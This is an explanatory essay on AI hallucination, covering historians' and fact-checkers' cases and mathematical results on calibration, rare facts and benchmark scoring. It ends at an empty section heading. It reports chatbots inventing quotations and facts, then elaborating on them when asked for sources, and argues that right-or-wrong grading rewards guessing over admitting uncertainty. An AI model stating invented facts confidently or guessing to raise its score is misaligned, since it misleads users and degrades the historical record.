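# How generative AI systems invent false statements, and what this does to public information and the historical record

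## The warnings and the terms they use

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Their replies are fluent and often right, but some state false things as fact, in the same tone as the true ones. Such a reply is a false answer, whatever caused it. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, describes an example in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026). He assigns his students a paragraph from the wartime diary of Setsuko S., a sixteen-year-old Japanese girl. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. In 2026 he asked three chatbots what she had said in it about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1944. Google's Gemini Pro produced a summary in which Setsuko was a typist on the island, and ChatGPT produced several lines of false direct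 quotation. Setsuko actually spent the war in the Japanese countryside and read about Saipan in a newspaper. When Sand asked for sources, both systems elaborated on their false answers. Only the Chinese system DeepSeek replied, in effect, that no verifiable record of the diary was available. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer or gives a reply that amounts to "I don't know".

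The warning about false answers makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence: systems invent facts and present them in confident language, some of the inventions reach the public, people believe them or act on them, and some become part of the historical record. The historical record here means the surviving sources, reference works and publications from which people know the past. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A system could invent many facts and do little damage if nobody repeated them, and an invented reference can end up in a book's footnotes without any reader believing anything because of it.

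In December 2024, just after President Biden pardoned his son, the television host Ana Navarro-Cárdenas posted a list of earlier presidents who had pardoned relatives. It included Woodrow Wilson, who had supposedly pardoned a brother-in-law named "Hunter deButts". Check Your Fact's *Did Woodrow Wilson Pardon A Brother-In-Law Named Hunter deButts?* (2024) found no evidence that Wilson had a brother-in-law of that name. The other two pardons on the list were real. The post drew more than 3 million views, according to the television station KSDK, and Navarro-Cárdenas later published a screenshot showing that the list came from ChatGPT. She evidently believed the claim, but the view count doesn't show how many of her readers did. The claim was also hard to disprove. The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history* quotes Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge,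 who wrote, "I can't prove Wilson didn't pardon a Hunter deButts." She could say only that no such man was Wilson's brother-in-law.

### Who has given the warning

The general press carried the warning within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In an April 2023 Fox News report, the policy analyst James Czerniawski said that chatbots could "mislead users about actual facts about events", and Christopher Alexander, an executive at a blockchain company, called misinformation the biggest danger to consumers. Misinformation here means false information that circulates, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

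A second Fox News report that month made the charge about history. When asked "Who was Al Gore Sr.?", ChatGPT described the Tennessee senator as one of the few Southern politicians who voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the Senate's handwritten roll call lists him among the 27 who voted against it. The report's wider claim, that chatbots offer a "hard-left version of politics and history", is much weaker because it rests on a few queries that the outlet chose and some of the complaint is about emphasis. For example, ChatGPT's account of Detroit's decline left out that Democrats had run the city since 1962.

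By the summer the argument had turned to whether the fault was permanent. "This isn't fixable," the linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press, in a story by O'Brien (2023), *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*. She expected the remaining errors to be about obscure subjects, where readers are least likely to notice them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had predicted that June that within two years the problem would be in a "much, much better place" and people would no longer be talking about it. Sand ran his test nearly a year after that date, and an unpublished school diary is the sort of obscure subject Bender had in mind.

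Academic warnings focus on gradual damage. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) coined the term "careless speech" for confident text that contains small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or misleading references. They consider these subtle errors a greater risk than glaring inventions because they can convince experts as well as laypeople and may "cumulatively degrade and homogenize knowledge over time". UNESCO has raised a similar concern about the history of the Holocaust.

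By 2026 fact-checkers and historians were basing their warnings on their own casework. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, warned in its annual report *A system under strain* that people increasingly receive ready-made summaries instead of weighing sources themselves. Many may not believe what they read there. By the charity's own figures, 54% of British adults use AI tools, but only 20% trust them to provide accurate information, and 5% would turn to one first to check a doubtful political claim during an election. However, people who tell a pollster they distrust a summary may still read no further.

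In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes testing ChatGPT on *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. ChatGPT first named Julius Streicher as the author, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. In the same session it correctly told her that Goebbels' diary mentioned the book, but in a later session it denied that the diary mentioned the book. On another occasion, Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a work by the British military writer Liddell Hart and gave a plausible context based on the wrong book. Waddington concludes that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool." She does not oppose the technology, which has led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known about.

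Sand worries that AI systems flatten the historical record, with the most popular sources crowding out the rest. In Gemini's summary, Setsuko's diary opens with the words "Now begins our cave life", which come from an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary often quoted in popular accounts of the battle of Saipan. Most English-language writing that links Japan to Saipan is about the battle, so Gemini invented a battle diary.

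The main counterargument is that the models are improving, and that even an imperfect chatbot may inform people better than the search results, social media and hearsay it replaces. Some researchers add that fears of misinformation are overblown in general. Google made the first argument in August 2026, when it objected that Full Fact's trial of chatbots had used out-of-date models and said that, in a retest, the Gemini website had "consistently debunked" the same false claims.

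### How a language model produces an answer

Everything a chatbot writes comes from one operation that the software repeats. The core of the system is a language model, which takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt c, the probability of a whole reply of n tokens is therefore a product:

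P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Waddington's question shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model answers it without looking anything up, and after the words "The author of *Der Giftpilz* was" it assigns 60% to "Julius" and 40% to "Ernst" (the figures are made up). Six in ten replies will then start with the wrong man. The model continues from its own output, so after "Julius" the token "Streicher" is almost certain, and the sentences that follow will fit Streicher as well.

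A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the figures above become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, so "Julius" rises from 60% to 69%. In its March 2026 guidance, the University of Edinburgh advises users to lower the temperature for "focused and factual" output. That helps when the true answer is already the most likely one, but otherwise it makes the system more consistently wrong.

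The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the token that comes next and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty −log P(actual next token). The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so what the model learns about the world depends on what its training text states and how often. Reliable statements are common in the data, so the output is often right, and Wachter and colleagues call such a model an "incidental" truth teller.

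Bender went further, telling O'Brien that when such text turns out correct, "that is by chance". Taken literally, this goes too far. A widely documented fact appears in the output repeatedly because many texts agree on it. Her description fits much better where training data is sparse and a model has only a name, a genre and a place to go on, as it did with Setsuko's diary.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare alternative replies and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Wachter and colleagues point to two side effects in earlier experiments: raters tend to favour assertive replies and replies that match what they already believe. So the confident tone has a source separate from what the model has learned about the subject. Post-training can also reward the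 model for declining to answer.

Many products add retrieval, in which the system turns the user's question into a search, usually of the web, and gives the model passages from the results to use in its reply. Retrieval can supply facts that are missing from the training data or newer than it, but it also makes the answer depend on what the search returns. According to the columnist Oppenheimer, an analyst named Sadeghi at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, saw this happen as the leading chatbots stopped declining questions about recent events and began searching for answers, many of them in "a very polluted information ecosystem". The model still generates its reply one token at a time, so it can garble a passage it has just received.

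### Three kinds of false answer

A hallucination, in the narrow sense, is a false answer that the system invented without support from its training data, its sources or the prompt. One example is the claim that Setsuko worked as a typist on Saipan. This kind of error happens when the model fills a gap in the data with likely-sounding text. Abstaining would prevent it, and so would retrieval, if the system could find the missing document.

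A repeated falsehood is one that was already in the source or the training text. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a case from February 2025, when an AI summary in Google's search results, the generated answer that appears above the links, presented "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact and cited an April Fool's joke. Retrieval didn't prevent the error because the joke was the source it retrieved. The remedy is to choose and weigh sources better.

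A misreported source is the opposite case, in which the source was right but the answer distorts it. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, asked Claude to summarise an article that he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude wrote that the article had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and contains no such figure. A reader can find an error like this by comparing the answer with the original, which Illingworth estimates takes about two minutes. He writes that he caught this one only because the paper was his.

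Technical papers use different distinctions. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that the source cannot confirm. An extrinsic addition may be true, so counting extrinsic hallucinations does not show how many answers are false. Another common scheme separates factuality errors, where the output conflicts with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, where it conflicts with the prompt or the documents supplied. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), this distinction matters in practice because retrieval is a standard remedy for factual errors, while contradictions of a source may call for consistency checks or better reasoning.

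A particular error can be hard to classify. The reply alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT invented its false statement about the elder Gore or repeated an existing claim. His son, the former vice president, used to say that his father lost his Senate seat for supporting civil rights legislation.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term in the field. In image processing, according to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025), it described a model's ability to add detail to a low-resolution picture, which was useful for recognising faces. Some of that approval remains in business. The president of Jasper AI, which sells writing tools to marketers, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because customers liked the unexpected ideas.

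Several writers object to calling false text a "hallucination". A human hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing, so *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) prefers "confabulation", the clinical term for a plausible fabrication produced without intent to deceive. Thorbecke reported for CNN in *AI tools make things up a lot, and that's a huge problem* (2023) that Meta's AI chief also used that word. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more accurate metaphor would help both researchers and the public understand the technology. Three psychiatrists, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, think the usual term stigmatises people who hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead.

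Other critics borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter doesn't need to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. The term clearly fits next-token prediction, and Wachter and colleagues drew on Frankfurt for their "careless speech". *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that the concept applies to agents, and that a language model isn't one. This objection has force against Frankfurt's fuller account, in which the speaker disguises what he is doing, but less against the simpler idea of text produced without regard for truth.

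The University of Edinburgh guidance also objects that "hallucination" humanises the software, hides the technical cause and moves blame away from developers. Axios, in *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), blamed AI makers, arguing that they could do more to limit the errors but were putting speed and scale first.

The choice of definition matters more than the choice of metaphor for anyone reading the evidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample tokens. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that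 a model repeats consistently because its training data was wrong, and call it "unhelpful" to lump the two together. A detector that looks for changing answers will miss these consistent errors. The field still had no agreed definition in February 2026, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026), so two studies that both report a "hallucination rate" may have counted different things.

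### Inaccuracy without intent

Shao's essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* offers communication researchers a way to study these errors. Misinformation researchers have mostly looked for a person with a motive, a bias or a mistaken belief behind the falsehood. Shao arranges inaccuracies on a ring by how much human agency they involve. Deliberate deception and badly framed prompts are on the lower arc. Hallucinations are at the top because the user starts the process but no person chooses the particular falsehood.

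Shao explains how a falsehood gets out using the Swiss cheese model from the study of accidents. Training data, the training process and the checks applied afterwards are three slices, each with holes, and an error passes when the holes line up. These slices make up the supply side. On the demand side, which begins when a person reads the answer, Shao looks at individual habits of trust, spread within groups, and institutions whose corrections assume a human author who can be challenged. Shao acknowledges that the persuasive power of hallucinations is still speculative and needs testing.

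The framework is useful for separating how errors arise from how they affect people, but its central category is too wide. Shao's opening example, Google's generated answer that bees power computers, repeated a joke written by a person, and ordinary source-checking would have caught it. Nobody at Google intended to make the false claim, but the error still involved human choice, because people there decided to put a generated answer above the links.

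## Mathematical proofs about why models invent facts

A language model trained only on true sentences can still state false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised paper the following April. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI. As an illustration, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

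The paper makes two arguments. The first is a theorem showing that a model pretrained on a large body of text will invent certain kinds of facts. The second is that most tests developers use to compare finished models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

A general proof that models invent facts is difficult because some models make no errors. A program that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free text. Kalai and colleagues address this by comparing writing statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

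They start with a large set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. Write |V| for the number of valid statements and |E| for the number of errors. The judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, presents statements one at a time. Half of them come from the same source as the training text, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The misclassification rate is the share of verdicts that are wrong, and the theorem links it to the share of false statements among those the model writes:

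generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model is, in a sense explained below.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|. That error appears in the test with probability only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the misclassification rate. In the second, the model gives valid statements a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to all statements at or below this threshold matches the share of real text made up of those statements. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must belong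 to errors.

The factor of two makes sense in the extreme case where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones. The verdicts are then no better than coin flips, so half of them are wrong. Twice one half is one, so nearly everything the model writes on that subject will be false. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn, and current models rarely misspell words. The theorem therefore predicts both that errors will occur and where they will occur.

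### Why the calibration term is small after pretraining

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to A and the share of real text that belongs to A. A model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero, so a small δ doesn't imply knowledge.

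Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises the penalty −log P(actual text). Imagine multiplying the probability of every statement in A by a factor s and rescaling so that all the probabilities still add up to one. At s = 1, the average penalty changes at a rate of

(model's probability of A) − (true share of A),

and the size of this difference is δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s will lower the penalty, which means that training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument applies to any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

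Kalai and colleagues also give some evidence from a real system by reprinting OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. In these plots, the pretrained model is well calibrated, but the model after reinforcement learning is noticeably less so. The theorem guarantees less about the second model, which is the one people use.

### Facts that appear once

To calculate a value for the bound, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from any pattern. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers. The training text contains N examples, and each gives either the correct answer to a question or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

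The theorem uses facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many facts are missing from it, a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one example is removed from the training data at random, the chance that the remaining data doesn't answer the same question is the singleton rate (leaving aside examples that say "I don't know"). The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next question will be about something the training data never answered. So the errors in the theorem come mainly from these unseen facts rather than from the singletons.

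With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on such data satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| now stands for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The authors' example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That leaves out the other terms. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on N. At one million examples it is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8 points. The table gives the results for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

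| Training examples (N) | Third term | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate that a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330,000 | 19.4 points | about 0% | 22.2% or less |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% or less |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% or less |

The guaranteed minimum in the table rises with N because the third term, which allows for the possibility that the training sample was unusual, shrinks. The singleton rate is the same in every row, so the table does not show that more data makes a model worse. Below about 330,000 examples the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing, although a model trained on so little data is unlikely to be more reliable. N is the number of examples of the kind of fact in question, not the number of words of text, so the guarantee may be weak for a narrow subject even if the whole corpus is enormous.

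The last column comes from a model constructed in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work. The model memorises every answer it has seen. On a question it has not seen, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that response appears in the training text, and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the simple 20% figure is about right for a calibrated model with plenty of data.

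The construction also shows how a model can escape the bound. A model that says "I don't know" to every birthday question it has not seen, instead of imitating the training text, makes no errors. Its δ rises to about 20%, because it gives no probability to true answers that make up about 20% of real text, and the guaranteed minimum of errors falls to zero. The theorem therefore implies that a model can avoid errors only if it stops matching the text it learned from.

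### An earlier theorem and a test on small models

The birthday result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. Their model produces statements without receiving questions, and it cannot abstain. The share of its statements that are false is at least the share of training facts that appear only once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms.

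Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it and are simple enough to train by the thousand. Each model learned from 10,000 film facts from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

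That is half the increase expected if the hallucination rate equalled the singleton rate. It is still consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, rose along with the share of rare facts. However, a bigram model also makes errors for another reason. After the genre "drama", it can pick the year of any drama in the data, because it no longer has access to the title. Some of its false statements therefore come from poor design, and we would not learn much about a modern system from them.

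Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about it. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tested, which included larger language models further trained on biographies. This supports the idea that better calibration comes with more invention. It also conflicts with the common practice of removing duplicates from training data.

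### Errors that rare facts do not explain

Some false answers come from how a model receives text, not from the rarity of a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, when the correct answer is one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right.

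The theorem also applies to models that represent a subject badly, because they will misclassify statements about it. One example is a trigram model, which chooses each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model can't distinguish them and will get at least half of the completions wrong, however much data it is trained on.

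Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) says the singleton rate for publications should be low, because researchers list their work on web pages and CVs and other people cite it. Chatbots still often invent references, and the paper suggests this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that the singleton bound, the part of the theory that produces numbers, does not explain the false citations that have caused the most trouble.

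Other errors come from questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, and from prompts unlike anything in the training text. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The theorems exclude these errors by assuming that the training text is true, but real training text contains many errors, so real error rates are probably higher than the bounds.

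### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers have many ways to reduce false answers after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain partly to how benchmarks score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected score is 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing would still have the higher expected score if the chance were 1%, so a model should never answer "I don't know" if the goal is the highest score.

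The mathematics here is trivial, as the paper acknowledges, so the argument depends on how common such grading is. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. In an example from the *Nature* version, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

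The authors propose adding a confidence target to the questions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The model with the 30% guess now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it would expect 0.2 points and should answer. (The September 2025 text prints the penalty for this target as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.)

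Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that each question state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks adopt the scheme instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests that few developers compete on. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

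Kalai and colleagues tested this in 2026 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors, but under ordinary grading it lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then told the models in each question that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. Under this rule the safeguard raised every model's score. GPT-5, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 on the scale with the one-point penalty.

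When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero on the penalty scale without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They answered too often even though the questions stated how much credit abstaining would earn. The paper also reports that the safeguard helped when there was no penalty, but that comparison is less informative because the procedure differed. In that condition the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

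The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which of two systems looks better, but not that leaderboards caused today's models to guess. The paper bases that claim on the observation that developers choose training data and designs partly by benchmark scores. This argument is reasonable but leaves the size of the effect unknown. Experiments that reward abstention during training test the idea more directly. The paper also acknowledges a practical objection, that people who use chatbots rarely state how confident an answer should be.

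### Confident errors as the best use of limited memory

Abstaining when unsure helps only if the model is unsure about the claims it would get wrong. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, February 2026) contains a theorem implying that a model with limited memory will often be confident about falsehoods.

Guo and Li treat the storage of facts as a membership test. A set of n facts is hidden in a far larger set of plausible statements, and no pattern distinguishes the facts from the rest. The model is trained on all the facts, stores what it can, and later gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be one of the facts. Guo and Li make the task easier than real life by assuming a closed world, in which every statement outside the known facts counts as false. This means the model never has to guess about facts missing from its training, and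 the only difficulty is limited storage space.

The theorem gives the minimum memory for n facts as about n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits. μ_K and μ_N are the distributions of the model's scores on facts and on non-facts, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are. In the simplest case, the model gives a score of 1 to every fact and to a fraction ε of the non-facts, and a score of 0 to the rest. The minimum is then log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Keeping the share of wrongly accepted non-facts to 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 10 bits. Each halving of the error rate requires one more bit per fact, and the memory needed to eliminate errors grows without limit as the set of plausible statements grows.

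One way to understand the result is to imagine that the model stores a short code for each fact because the full fact would take too much space. Every true fact matches a stored code, but some false statements also match one by chance, and the model has no stored information to tell them apart. Even a low rate of false matches matters because there are so many possible falsehoods. With a billion of them, a 1% rate means the model assigns full confidence to ten million false statements.

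Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic penalty and with a fixed amount of memory, a model does best by giving all the facts high confidence and giving each non-fact either zero or the same confidence as a fact. Forgetting some facts or giving everything a middling score is not optimal. They found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings, and in existing language models that they trained further on made-up identifiers and on real ISBNs (book identification numbers).

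A developer can make a model abstain more often by raising the confidence it needs before it answers. The model will then give fewer false answers, but it will also refuse more questions it could have answered correctly. Guo and Li conclude that such adjustments reduce one of these errors by increasing the other and can't remove both. Retrieval does better because the model can look up facts instead of having to store them. The theory may also help explain why models invent references, since a title can appear in the training text many times and still take up too much of a model's capacity to be stored exactly.

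The theorem depends on how much memory a model devotes to arbitrary facts. Current models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that little of this capacity goes to such facts, because learning grammar and reasoning reduces the training penalty more and so takes priority. If a company found a way to devote much more capacity to arbitrary facts, the rate of confident errors would fall.

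### False statements in proportion to new ones

Within the framework that Kalai and Vempala set up in 2024, Das and Srivastava, in *Innovation* (May 2026), prove that giving up calibration would not by itself let a model avoid hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data, and show that the hallucination rate is nearly as high as the innovation rate, whether or not the model is calibrated.

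Suppose that there are at most K true statements, and that |U| plausible statements are missing from the training data. For any small failure probability q, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − q:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q|U|))

If K is a millionth of |U| and q is 1%, the expression in brackets is 0.9999, so almost every new statement the model generates is false. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements will mostly generate false ones because true ones are so rare. If it concentrates its probability on a single new statement, it has no information about which one is true.

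The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for birthdays and for events in an unpublished diary, but wrong for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add has good reason to write that 3,812 + 4,075 = 7,887 even if that sum never appeared in its training data, but under the assumption, 7,888 would be an equally likely answer. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it. A correct inference from two Wikipedia articles would count as a hallucination if it never appeared in Wikipedia.

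Das and Srivastava also remove an assumption from the 2024 work. Kalai and Vempala needed it to rule out the possibility that enough training data would eliminate hallucination, because one of their bounds weakened as the data grew. But Das and Srivastava's bound in terms of missing facts is smaller by a factor of K + 1, so with a million true statements it guarantees very little.

Their experiment is only suggestive. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new text closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges, humans and four language models, decided whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. The researchers also note that feedback might break the link, since a model may be able to produce new statements that are true if something checks and corrects its output.

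### Error rates in language generation

Researchers have also studied whether a program can learn to produce only valid text from examples alone. In the model that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a "language" is an infinite set of strings, and the program is given a collection of possible languages. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one by one. After each example, the program has to produce an unseen string from the same language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable, meaning that one could number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on, some program eventually stops making errors.

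In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang study the case where errors may continue forever at a limited rate. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection of languages on which the lowest long-run error rate any program can achieve is β. They also construct a collection in which the opponent can prevent any given program from ever producing a correct string.

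These negative results all concern uncountable collections of languages. The languages that a computer program can define form a countable collection, because one can number the programs, so the 2024 result still holds for them and errors eventually stop. But "eventually" can mean after any finite number of errors, and a program can be correct by keeping to a narrow part of the language. A later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the language in the long run, which is the best possible in the worst case. This branch of theory doesn't give an error rate for a model with a fixed amount of training.

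### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Emily Bender said in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable." Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that it is inevitable for any language model, however large, and give three kinds of mathematical proof.

One proof is a diagonal argument of the kind Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The paper extends this to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed construction still guarantees only one, because it assigns question k to model number k mod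 (k + 1), which is always k. A different numbering would fix this.

The more basic objection is that the argument defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. It shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, which is a much weaker claim than that every model will state falsehoods about the actual world. It also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the answer defined as correct is something else.

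The second proof by Mohsin and colleagues uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, and Mohsin and colleagues show that a language model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many of them. But in their proof the model can only answer yes or no. A system that runs the program for up to a million steps, outputs "it stops" if the program stops by then, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" will never make a false statement. The third proof is a counting argument that a model of finite size can't store every possible set of facts. It has the same weakness, because the model can output "I don't know" when asked about facts it didn't store.

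Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

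Kalai and colleagues are right that, logically, a system can avoid all false statements if it answers few enough questions. But their database is not much like a chatbot, and the interesting question is how many questions a system can answer before it makes errors. Here Guo and Li's theorem is a stronger challenge than the diagonal argument. If a model is as confident in some false statements as in true ones, abstaining when uncertain won't exclude them, and a stricter threshold will also block correct answers. On current evidence, a general-purpose model that answers from memory alone will probably always make some errors, though developers can greatly reduce the rate. The limit is weaker for systems that can look things up or check their own work.

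### From the theorems to actual products

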